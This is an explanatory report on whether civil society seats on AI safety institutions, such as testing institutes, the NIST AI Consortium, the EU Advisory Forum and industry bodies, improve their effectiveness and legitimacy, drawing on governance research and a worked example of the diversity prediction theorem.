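# Civil Society Seats on AI Safety Institutions: Effectiveness and Legitimacy

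## What are AI safety institutions, and what would a civil society seat be?

An AI safety institution is a body that tests advanced AI models, sets safety standards for them, or advises those who do. Governments, companies and groups of governments run such bodies. Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes in November 2023, and by July 2026 an international network of them had ten members, including Kenya and the European Union. Organised groups outside government and business, such as rights groups, unions and safety campaigns, want a formal place in these institutions. Their demand raises two separate questions: whether their presence would improve decisions, and whether it would only make people more willing to accept them.

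### Three kinds of institution

A government testing institute employs researchers who check AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user to make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes all have technical staff, a narrow remit for the safety of advanced AI, and no power to regulate. Such institutes mostly depend on companies to give them access to models. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it tests leading models before their release. The American institute has about $10 million a year and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI"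 with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and the institute is now called NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Unlike these institutes, the EU's AI Office can demand information from developers and penalise them (Variengien and Martinet, 2024, *AI Safety Institutes*).

Advisory and standards bodies write opinions, guidelines and technical standards for others to apply, and seldom test anything themselves. Two advisory bodies serve the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, whose subjects include model classification and evaluation methods, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. The Advisory Forum brings together companies, academics and civil society. Voluntary standards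 aren't binding, but in the EU standards can feed into regulation, and disputes over their wording then affect what every developer in the market must do.

Company-run bodies let AI developers work on safety together. The best known is the Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023. The Forum's *Our mission* lists its tasks as identifying good practice, advancing the science of AI safety, and helping companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. Only firms able to build or deploy the most capable models can join, according to the Forum's *Membership*, and representatives of those firms make up the board.

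These bodies decide what to test, what counts as too risky, what to publish and what to recommend. Each decision requires technical knowledge, but that knowledge doesn't fully settle any of them. CAISI concentrates on what NIST calls "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, while the British institute also studies how AI could influence people's views. That difference reflects priorities as much as science. Variengien and Martinet suggested that institutes could help governments set the thresholds beyond which a danger becomes intolerable. Setting those thresholds requires someone to judge how much danger to accept, and for whose benefit.

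Publication is just as contentious. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute argued for the greatest possible openness about tests, except for details that could help an attacker. The American centre, by contrast, stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The institutes' recommendations range from advice to a single company about its safeguards to guidance for a whole industry.

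### Who counts as civil society

Civil society means organised groups outside government and business, such as rights groups, consumer groups, unions and safety campaigns. Academics and technical experts are a separate category here, as they often are in international practice. The UN's 1992 summit in Rio recognised nine "major groups", and Stakeholder Forum's *The Major Groups* lists business, unions, scientists and non-governmental organisations separately.

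In AI, the boundary of civil society is much less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, lists the Mozilla Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute among its "civil society" reviewers. The same list includes RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the US government; the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences; and NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. Legal form doesn't separate civil society from industry, since the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is also a non-profit. Groups that take company money are harder to place. They may criticise their funders freely, but a seat meant to check companies is less useful if its holder needs their goodwill. The worry is capture, in which a body comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to check. Araujo and colleagues thought that government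 status may have lowered this risk for the first institutes, though they still counted closeness to industry among the challenges.

It is also hard to say whether technical evaluators count as civil society. Non-profit organisations such as METR, which helped to found the field of safety testing, sit outside both government and business, but they bring technical skills that they can use only with access to companies' models. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives independent evaluation to research institutions, while civil society acts as a guardian of values and provides oversight. Some campaign groups also do serious research, so the roles overlap, but separating them helps when weighing evidence. If RAND counts as civil society, any evidence that experts improve decisions becomes evidence that civil society does, and a consumer group's case for a seat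 could then rest on the experts' record instead of its own.

### From observing to setting the agenda

A seat is a formal, standing place in a body, with stated rights to see documents, speak, propose or vote. Those rights vary so much that "having a seat" conveys little on its own. Power delegation, the extent to which participants can shape the decision itself, matters most.

Observers have very little power over decisions. In UN talks on sustainable development, recognised groups receive the official documents, circulate their own and hold side events, according to the United Nations' *The voice of civil society at Rio+20* (2012). Governments do most of the negotiating.

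Consultation invites people to comment but gives them no permanent place and no share in the decision. CAISSI, for instance, is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on NIST draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability an AI model gives a person attempting some task. Anyone can comment, and the centre's staff then decide what to do with the comments.

Members of the EU's Advisory Forum have advisory seats. According to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*, they serve two-year terms and give opinions when asked by the Commission or the AI Board, a committee of member states. Neither body has to follow the advice. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which has a staff member on the Forum, welcomed it as the only formal body under the EU AI Act with a mandated role for civil society. But ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*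 (2026) also warned of "box-ticking", because the voting rules and the make-up of working groups were still undecided in July 2026.

A voting seat gives its holder a share in the decision. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, has more than 400 members, including companies, public bodies and educational organisations. They pay fees, seek consensus and vote only when they cannot reach it, as Verhulst (2016) explained in *The Practice and Craft of Multistakeholder Governance*.

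A group without a vote can still have power over the agenda. From 1998 the UN Commission on Sustainable Development held dialogues between governments and the major groups. Organisers from each group worked out the content with the Commission's officers, drafted the opening papers and chose their own speakers, according to the United Nations' *Background information on Major Groups participation in the CSD*. Governments still made the final decisions. In a testing institute, helping to choose which dangers to test for could well matter more than voting on the finished report, since a voting member can only choose among options that others have put forward.

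Groups without a seat can still exert outside pressure through courts, legislatures, the press, campaigns or published research. The case for a seat therefore depends on what it would add to those routes.

### The word "multistakeholder" and the internet comparison

Multistakeholder governance is rule-making in which governments, companies, technical experts and civil society all take part. In a speech published by the Internet Governance Project (2024), internet governance scholar Milton Mueller traced the word "multistakeholder" to the UN summits of the 1990s. The founders of the main internet bodies had talked of "privatization". The internet community adopted the UN's word between 2002 and 2005, during the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, when governments were challenging the community's right to make policy. Kummer (2013), in *Multistakeholder Cooperation*, recalls the usual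 phrase as "private sector leadership", and found that "multistakeholder" first appeared in the summit's main documents in 2003, in a passage about web portals for indigenous peoples.

Part of the label's appeal was its vagueness. Mueller complained that anyone can invite a crowd and claim the title, and argued that the real question is "who decides?" Raymond and DeNardis (2015), in *Multistakeholderism*, offered a more precise definition, in which at least two classes of actor govern a public matter together under procedural rules that spread authority among them. Their four classes (states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society) allow eleven combinations, and the distribution of power can vary within each. They found that internet governance often falls short of its own multistakeholder rhetoric.

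The internet is the usual comparison for AI because civil society has worked beside governments and companies on that global technology for more than two decades. They work together in bodies such as ICANN, which coordinates domain names, and the Internet Governance Forum, where they discuss policy. In *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, Komaitis (2023) concluded from that experience that AI governance should give civil society a seat and should include the Global South (low- and middle-income countries) from the beginning.

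Internet governance offers good evidence of how civil society seats work in practice, but much weaker evidence of whether a seat can restrain a company. Early internet bodies coordinated a shared technical resource. ICANN's authority rests on the root zone, the master list of top-level names such as .com, and everyone online gains from having only one list, so rivals have a reason to keep taking part. Mueller pointed out that AI has no root zone, and he found it laughable to expect such divergent interests to agree on one institution. He was writing about global AI governance, and a national testing institute needs no worldwide agreement. But the institute checks powerful firms, which can lose time and money if a test goes badly and can often decline to take part. ICANN's founders faced this problem to a lesser degree. The institute also handles trade secrets and information about weapons,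 whereas the Internet Governance Forum streams and archives its proceedings.

### Effective, legitimate, or both

Effectiveness is how well a body's decisions achieve its stated purpose, which here is reducing harm from AI. Some institutions have other purposes too. CAISI's mandate, for example, includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and a rights group with a seat there might think some of that regulation prevents harm.

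Arguments about civil society seats often conflate two meanings of legitimacy. Perceived legitimacy, which surveys can measure, is the belief among those affected that a body has the right to decide and uses it properly. Normative legitimacy is whether the body actually has that right, which a survey can't establish because it doesn't depend on what people believe. For example, a well-publicised advisory council that nobody listens to might raise an institution's perceived legitimacy for years without improving its normative legitimacy.

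Political scientists also divide legitimacy by its source. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the EU, distinguished input legitimacy, which a body gains when its decisions reflect the wishes of the people they affect, from output legitimacy, which it gains by solving those people's problems. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, or process legitimacy, which depends on whether the procedure is open, accountable and fair. A union official on a testing institute's board might contribute to all three by bringing members' concerns, demanding reasons for a decision and catching a mistake. Output legitimacy overlaps with effectiveness, so a seat that improved decisions would probably bring some legitimacy too. But a seat that made the process more legitimate wouldn't necessarily make the institute more effective, because a fair procedure can still produce a useless test.

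Advocates tend to claim that civil society participation improves both effectiveness and legitimacy. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a Columbia convening, gives reasons for participation including local knowledge that developers miss, a counterweight to conflicts of interest, and legitimacy and trust. Local knowledge could improve a test, and one can check whether it did, but showing that participation builds trust requires separate evidence. Verhulst reviewed seven internet initiatives and concluded that legitimacy and effectiveness are sometimes in tension.

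The table gives an invented case for each combination, using perceived legitimacy because it is the easier kind to observe.

| | People affected accept the body's right to decide | People affected do not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| **Its decisions reduce harm** | An institute with union and consumer members finds a dangerous flaw, and the developer fixes it | A closed institute gets the same flaw fixed, but the public believes it works for the companies |
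| **Its decisions do little to reduce harm** | A balanced and popular council writes a safety code that developers ignore | A company panel approves every model, and outsiders dismiss its verdicts |

Real institutions are harder to classify. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British institute, whose staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, has found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. Expertise can evidently help an institute a great deal in finding such gaps, but they become less harmful only once somebody closes them. Whether the public accepts the institute is a separate question.

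Showing that a seat improved a decision requires following the decision from draft to result. Suppose an institute's draft plan for testing a chatbot does not cover the advice the chatbot gives people in a mental health crisis. A member from a patients' group proposes a test, the test finds dangerous answers, and the developer corrects them. Comparing the draft and final plans would show that the decision changed. Minutes or letters would show whether the member caused the change or whether a lawsuit or newspaper story had already forced it. Showing improvement would also require some measure of harm to users afterwards, ideally compared with the same measure for a similar institute with no such member. A complete record of this kind is probably rare, and partial records support narrower conclusions. A changed test plan is good evidence of influence but not of improvement, since members can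 also talk an institute into worse tests. Attendance figures reveal hardly anything about effectiveness, and a rise in public trust after the seats were filled would be evidence only of perceived legitimacy.

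## Who sits on AI safety bodies today?

Civil society groups can be standing members of two of the main AI safety institutions in Europe and the United States, the EU's Advisory Forum and a research consortium run by NIST. The Advisory Forum gives advice, and the consortium develops ways to measure AI. Neither can stop a company from releasing a model. Government staff do the official testing, mostly with the companies' consent. The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies.

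### The British and American testing institutes

The British government chooses the leaders of its AI Security Institute. In September 2026 it named Jade Leung as vice-chair. She had been the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with helping to build the institute's technical research and mentions no role for outside groups in her appointment.

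The institute recruits from outside government and could hire people who have worked for unions or rights groups. Hiring them can supply much of the knowledge that civil society offers, but not a check on the institute's managers, because employees answer to those managers. A union's representative would answer to the union and could object when the managers ignored a warning.

The American institute began as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now CAISSI. It is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News reported in November 2026 that the institute had no permanent leader.

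In the United States, the threat to an institute's independence may come from the government itself, although arguments for outside seats usually treat industry as the main threat. A civil society member with a fixed term and the right to publish a dissent might discourage political interference, but one the administration could dismiss at will would offer little protection.

Outsiders also lack basic information about how the American tests work. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, the most capable ones, in August 2026, but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared the following month. Anyone may comment on NIST's draft guidance about measuring uplift, but people can't usefully comment on testing terms they haven't read. A civil society member of CAISSI might benefit more from the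 right to see documents than from a vote.

### The NIST AI Consortium

NIST set up the consortium alongside the original AI Safety Institute so that companies, universities and other organisations could contribute to standards for measuring AI safety. It started with about 200 members and grew to more than 280. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, dropping the word "safety", and gave it a wider purpose that includes promoting the use of American AI.

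NIST screens applicants, accepts only organisations, and requires each one to sign a research agreement naming every person who will take part. It invites organisations with "relevant technical capabilities" and selects from complete applications in the order they arrive. A rights group with its own engineers could well qualify, but a patients' association with no technical staff might find it harder, even if it knows a great deal about harm. The first-come rule also doesn't stop companies from filling most of the places.

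Members work in six task groups. One writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that go into a process led by the private sector. Others work on templates for documenting AI models, a tool kit for assessing risks and impacts, and chemical and biological security. NIST chose these subjects, but one group's job is to identify and rank gaps in the science of AI evaluation, with input from several kinds of organisation. A civil society member of that group might have some power over the agenda, though others will decide the final standards.

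Membership also restricts what an organisation can say in public. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the agreement limits members' public statements about the consortium to one prescribed passage, which describes the collaboration in favourable terms. Members may share official announcements on social media only if NIST is the original source, and they must send drafts of opinion articles to NIST for clearance.

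These rules make some sense for companies, which might otherwise advertise their membership as a government endorsement of their products. They are a much greater burden on a campaign group, because publicity is often its main source of influence. A group that discovered a serious fault in the consortium's work would have to choose between keeping quiet and risking its place. The rules cover statements about the consortium, so a member could presumably still criticise AI companies in general.

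Outsiders can't easily judge what members have achieved. NIST hasn't published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Without public drafts or minutes, even a member that greatly improved a standard would struggle to prove it.

### The international network of institutes

The government institutes meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They adopted the present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the United Kingdom also became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts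 to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

Civil society organisations are not members of the network, but they have begun to attend its meetings. The AI Security Institute described the San Diego workshops as exchanges with researchers and industry. The institute said the guests at the network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul included civil society organisations as well as industry leaders. An invitation to one meeting gives no right to attend the next, and the institute did not report that the guests contributed to the network's guidance.

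That guidance, the network's first, advises independent evaluators on how to define the aim of a test, choose benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), make results comparable and get a model to perform at its best. Most of this is technical, and a consumer group would probably have little to add on keeping logs, but it may have more to contribute on the aim of a test. In an article published alongside the guidance, France's institute recommended that evaluators with limited resources first establish which decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. People affected by the decision may have a good idea of what "for whom" should mean.

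The network's members also bring interests other than science. NIST (2026) promised that the American institute would use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement. Adding civil society would therefore add new interests to those already represented.

### The EU's Advisory Forum

The EU has gone furthest in giving civil society formal seats. Article 67 of the AI Act created the Advisory Forum, and the European Commission appoints its members from people and organisations with recognised expertise in AI. On 1 June 2026 the Commission announced 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applications. They can renew their terms once.

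Five organisations have permanent places. Two are the EU agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity. The other three, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, write Europe's technical standards. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can also invite observers.

The law requires the Forum to include industry, start-ups, small and medium-sized companies, civil society and academia. It must also balance commercial with non-commercial interests and, on the commercial side, smaller companies with larger ones. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), these rules are meant to prevent any one category from dominating the advice.

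ECNL counted 36 of the 174 members, about 21 per cent, as representing organisations registered as non-profits, and objected that only a fifth of the seats had gone to groups working for rights and the public interest. Whether this breaks the duty of balance depends on how one reads that duty. If it means equal shares for the five listed groups, civil society would get about 35 seats, close to the 36 it has. If it means an equal split between commercial and non-commercial interests, the non-commercial side would need 87 seats, with about 51 coming from universities and other public bodies.

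The count of 36 may also overstate the number of seats held by groups independent of business, because a trade association can register as a non-profit. ECNL has an obvious interest in a larger civil society share, but its count is specific enough to check against the Commission's public register.

Members have more rights over the Forum's procedure than over its subject matter. According to the European Commission, they elect two co-chairs, who must also reflect the balance of interests, and adopt their own rules of procedure. They can set up sub-groups and invite outside experts. The Forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report. But it gives opinions on request, so if neither the Commission nor the AI Board asks about, say, the effect of chatbots on children, a member who thinks the subject is urgent has no assured way to get a formal opinion to them.

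Standards are the exception. Under Articles 40 and 41 of the Act, the Commission must consult the Forum when it prepares a standardisation request, through which it asks the European standards organisations to write a standard, and when it drafts common specifications, which are technical rules it can adopt itself. It can ignore the Forum's advice, and it must also consult other stakeholders.

This is still probably the most valuable right civil society holds on any of these bodies. A request determines what a standard must cover, and companies that follow the finished standard can use it to show they comply with the law. A Forum member who persuaded the Commission to include accessibility for disabled people in a request would affect every developer who later used the standard. The three organisations that write the standards would also sit on the Forum, with permanent places and much more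 experience of the subject.

The Commission took nine months after applications closed to finish selecting the Forum's members, so the Forum missed some important work. Meanwhile, in the first half of 2026, officials worked on guidelines about prohibited practices and high-risk AI systems, and the EU negotiated the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. ECNL complained that all of this work lacked structured input from stakeholders.

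In April 2026, ECNL brought together more than 35 organisations and researchers to urge the AI Office to set up the Forum. The Commission announced the members less than two months later, but the selection was already under way, so the timing alone doesn't show that the appeal worked. The delay shows that a legal right to a seat has little value until someone is appointed, but it doesn't show that the guidelines are worse than they would have been. On 7 July 2026, five weeks after the appointments, the Forum still had no co-chairs.

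### The Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel's 60 members sit as individual experts, and the Act requires them to be independent of AI providers. The Panel advises the Commission on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many kinds of task. When asked, it also advises national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale.

The Panel's experts can prompt an investigation themselves, whereas Forum members mostly respond to questions. Under Article 90 of the Act, the Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then use its powers to investigate the model.

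The Act includes civil society in discussion of the rules in general but relies on experts when a particular model looks dangerous. An alert could seriously damage a company, so it needs good technical evidence, and experts with no stake in the outcome are less likely to misuse it. The drawback is that people who learn of harm through their work with patients, migrants or tenants have to persuade a scientist or an official to act.

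### The companies' own bodies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Only companies can join it or sit on its board, so civil society groups can take part only as project partners or recipients of information. Without a seat, a group may miss the discussions in which companies agree what normal precautions look like. It doesn't miss a vote on whether a dangerous model goes on sale, because the Forum doesn't license models or punish members.

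Three companies now want a body with a larger role. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

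The details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and had discussed several well-known people as possible chief executives. Later reports said it would set standards for pre-release tests and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that its enforcement powers remained unclear. As of early December 2026, the companies appear not to have announced a launch, a chief executive or any public-interest seats.

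The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look better than it is. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, supervises FINRA and approves its rules, and FINRA's by-laws require governors from outside the industry to outnumber those from within it. The AI companies had also wanted federal oversight at first, but their plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Without a supervisor to correct decisions that favour the founders, the composition of the board matters even more.

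Funding raises the same concern, because the authority would depend on the companies whose models it tested. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, since large-scale testing requires expensive computing and highly paid specialists. His account of the costs is fair, and few governments have matched such spending. A few public-interest members could ask awkward questions about a test, but they couldn't replace the lost funding if an unhappy company withdrew.

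Some of the criticism has come from within the industry. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He argued that the real disagreement was over who writes the rules, who takes part and whose interests the rules protect. Cohere competes with those developers, so Gomez has a commercial reason to object. His complaint could lead to seats for smaller companies but none for consumers or workers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) argued in July that early design choices would decide whether a regulator on the FINRA model could work. Those choices include who sits on the board, which will be harder to change once the founders have taken their seats.

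### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The company leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which includes the AI company xAI. CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) lists no civil society group among the signatories.

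The companies promised to set up strong internal controls and to work with an independent external auditor to check them. Each also promised that a committee of its board would study the reports of internal and external auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Regulators cannot enforce a moral obligation, but the accord allows for these steps to become law later.

These promises put the oversight inside each company. A company could appoint a consumer advocate to its board committee, but the published steps don't require it to. Directors also have legal duties to the company, which would limit how far the advocate could act for the public. The external auditor offers more independence, depending on who chooses and pays it and whether the public can read its findings.

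Commentators disagreed about whether voluntary control is enough. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after recent hacking incidents involving AI. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, wanted legal liability and regulation instead. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path to self-regulation but found that it left other governance questions open.

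Trump suggested a committee of about ten people and said he would consult industry before naming someone to oversee the agreement. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It isn't clear whether this is the same committee. The other members named in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) are also officials: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

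Trump said the Force will "reach out" to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. This promises all of them consultation, but the AI companies had already met the President and signed the agreement. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force also has no statutory authority. Even a full seat on it would therefore carry little formal power.

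### Where the seats are and where the decisions are

The table runs from the most participation to the least.

| Body | Who chooses its members or staff | Place for civil society | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Advisory Forum | European Commission | Advisory seats; 36 of 174 members represent non-profits | Gives opinions on request; the Commission must consult it on standards |
| NIST AI Consortium | NIST | Membership for organisations with technical skills, with limits on public statements | Drafts standards and methods of measurement |
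| International network of institutes | Member governments | Guests at the 2026 meeting | Writes guidance for evaluators |
| CAISSI (United States) | US government | Public comment on draft guidance | Tests models; writes guidance |
| Super Intelligence Force | US President | Promised consultation | Coordinates federal work on AI |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | British government | No announced seat | Tests models; advises on safeguards |
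| EU Scientific Panel | European Commission | None as such; experts sit as individuals | Advises on general-purpose AI; sends alerts about risky models |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Possible partner, but not a member | Identifies good practice; shares information |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (reported plan) | Founding companies, it appears | None announced | Would set standards for tests and incident reports, and certify auditors |
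| Company board committees under the White House accord | Each company | None required | Would review audit reports on safety controls |

Civil society's place is most secure in discussions of rules and methods, and least secure in evaluations of particular models. Secrecy explains part of this, because few people should see the results of a test for help with biological weapons, while a draft standard can circulate widely. But secrecy doesn't explain why the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes much of its work, has no civil society members. The simpler explanation is that companies founded the Forum for themselves.

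None of these seats gives civil society a share in the decision to release a model, which the company that built it makes within the limits of the law. In Europe, the Advisory Forum advises the Commission, which can fine developers, so its members' advice can lead to enforcement if the Commission acts on it. An American group in the NIST consortium has less direct influence, because its proposal would have to get through the task group and then the private standards process, and a company would still have to choose to adopt the result.

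## How could a seat make a decision better or worse?

A civil society member can reduce harm only through other people. A disability group on the EU's Advisory Forum would need the Forum to act, then the Commission, the standards organisations and finally the developers, and any of them might not. The group's involvement could also do harm, for example by delaying a rule that was already good enough.

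Most of the theory about such chains comes from environmental policy. *The Environmental Performance of Participatory and Collaborative Governance* (Newig, Challies and colleagues, 2017) describes 19 mechanisms through which participation can improve or worsen environmental results. Researchers in that field can test their claims against a long record, which includes the 305 case studies that Newig, Challies and colleagues analysed in *Does stakeholder participation improve environmental governance?*

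In AI, the expectations are similar but the evidence is thinner. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reviewed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations and identified five expected benefits of involving stakeholders, including better anticipation of risks and more public scrutiny. The study also surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. It found that companies mostly involved stakeholders for commercial reasons, such as pleasing customers, and that their usual practice did little to produce the five benefits. The study covers product development, not safety institutions, but it is a good reason to treat the benefits as hypotheses.

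### New information about harms

Suppose a domestic violence charity learns from its clients that abusers are using AI agents to find partners who have moved away. A member from the charity tells a testing institute, the institute adds a test for this kind of search, and developers block such searches. The institute's engineers might never have thought of the test, because none of them talks to victims.

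According to Newig and colleagues, this chain works only if participants have relevant knowledge that officials lack, the process lets them contribute it, and officials are willing to use it. In an earlier review, *More Effective Natural Resource Management Through Participatory Governance*, Newig (2009) noted that some scholars doubt lay people could supply much knowledge that officials lack, since many environmental decisions are highly technical. In AI, whether they could depends on the subject. The charity knows a great deal about how abusers behave but probably nothing about whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen.

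If this mechanism were at work, the harm would appear in the institute's papers only after the member raised it, and a test plan would change soon afterwards.

### Trading information for access

*NGO Influence in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues, 2015) uses an exchange theory of influence, borrowed from research on lobbying, to explain why officials let outsiders in. Officials are unsure what a decision will do and how people will react to it, and they can't easily find out themselves. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) collect that sort of information and want to reach the people who decide. So officials grant access, NGOs supply information, and the final policy differs from the one officials would have chosen alone. Both sides know that NGOs pick information that suits their cause. Officials try to screen NGOs, but perfect screening would take too many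 resources, so they accept some bias in return for free research.

Tallberg and colleagues tested the theory by surveying NGOs involved in the UN, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and three regional organisations. Of the 900 NGOs they approached, 423 completed the questionnaire. Each rated its own influence from 1 to 10. At the UN, an NGO that very commonly supplied expertise and the views of stakeholders scored about 2.3 points higher than one that supplied neither. NGOs with many opportunities for access scored higher than those with none, by about 1.6 points at the UN, 3.3 at UNEP and 3.6 at the regional organisations. Staff numbers had no consistent effect. NGOs that supplied information also tended to have greater access at the UN and UNEP, as the theory predicts, but not at the regional organisations.

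These results only partly support the theory. NGOs may misjudge their own influence, although those that depend on membership fees, and so have a reason to exaggerate it, didn't rate themselves significantly higher than the rest. Some groups may have gained access because they were already influential. The researchers' test didn't find that information counted for more when a group had access, though they had expected it to. Their definition of an NGO also included business associations and research institutes, so the survey isn't purely about civil society.

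On this theory, AI companies should get plenty of a testing institute's attention without a formal seat, because the institute most needs access to models and only the companies can provide it. A charity with rare data about harm might also be invited whenever the institute needs the data, but lose that invitation once the institute has hired its own specialist. A formal seat would matter most to a group with information that officials would rather not hear, such as evidence that an earlier test missed something, because officials won't trade access for it.

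### Correcting a shared bias

An outsider can improve a group's judgement even without knowing more than its members. The diversity prediction theorem, which the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page made well known, explains how. It applies when several people estimate a quantity and the group takes the mean of their estimates:

**Squared error of the mean = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates**

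The variance is the average squared difference between each estimate and the group's mean. The proof starts by splitting each person's error into the difference between their estimate and the mean, plus the difference between the mean and the truth. When these errors are squared and averaged, the cross terms cancel because the differences from the mean add up to zero. This leaves the variance plus the squared error of the mean.

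In an invented example, four panel members estimate the chance that a safeguard will fail at 2, 2, 3 and 3 per cent, when the true chance is 6 per cent. Their mean is 2.5. An outsider then joins and estimates 12 per cent. This is further from the truth than any other estimate, yet it moves the mean to 4.4 and reduces its squared error from 12.25 to 2.56. The four members all guessed too low, so the outsider's overestimate cancels part of their error.

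If the truth is instead 3 per cent, the outsider adds the same variance as before, but the original members were nearly right, so the new estimate makes the mean less accurate.

| | Mean | Average individual squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth 6, four members | 2.5 | 12.5 | 0.25 | 12.25 |
| Truth 6, with the outsider | 4.4 | 17.2 | 14.64 | 2.56 |
| Truth 3, four members | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
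| Truth 3, with the outsider | 4.4 | 16.6 | 14.64 | 1.96 |

With these estimates, the outsider helps whenever the truth is above 3.45 per cent and does harm whenever it is below.

The way the panel combines its views matters just as much. Suppose it votes on whether the risk exceeds 4 per cent instead of averaging the estimates. The outsider loses four to one and the panel gets the answer wrong, although the mean of 4.4 per cent would have given the right one. Using the median, or middle estimate, would hardly help, because it rises only to 3 per cent. To get a majority, the outsider would have to persuade two of the other four members. An estimate alone can't do that, so the outsider would need evidence that might, such as a file of incident reports.

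A seat helps more when the existing members share a bias and the body's way of combining views lets a minority affect the result. Adding more people with the same background doesn't remove the bias. A formula in lecture slides by Page shows why. If n people make estimates, the expected squared error of their mean is B² + Var/n + Cov × (n − 1)/n, where B is their average bias, Var is the average random scatter in their estimates, and Cov measures how far their errors move together. As the group grows, the scatter term shrinks towards zero but the bias term stays the same, so a hundred engineers who all overlook the same danger will be about as wrong as four.

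The theorem does not prove that diversity reduces error, though enthusiasts sometimes treat it as proof. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, pointed out that a new estimate changes both the variance and the average individual error. In one of the paper's examples, the variance more than triples, yet the squared error of the mean grows more than fortyfold. Page has also warned against simply choosing the most diverse group, since its members must on average be less accurate.

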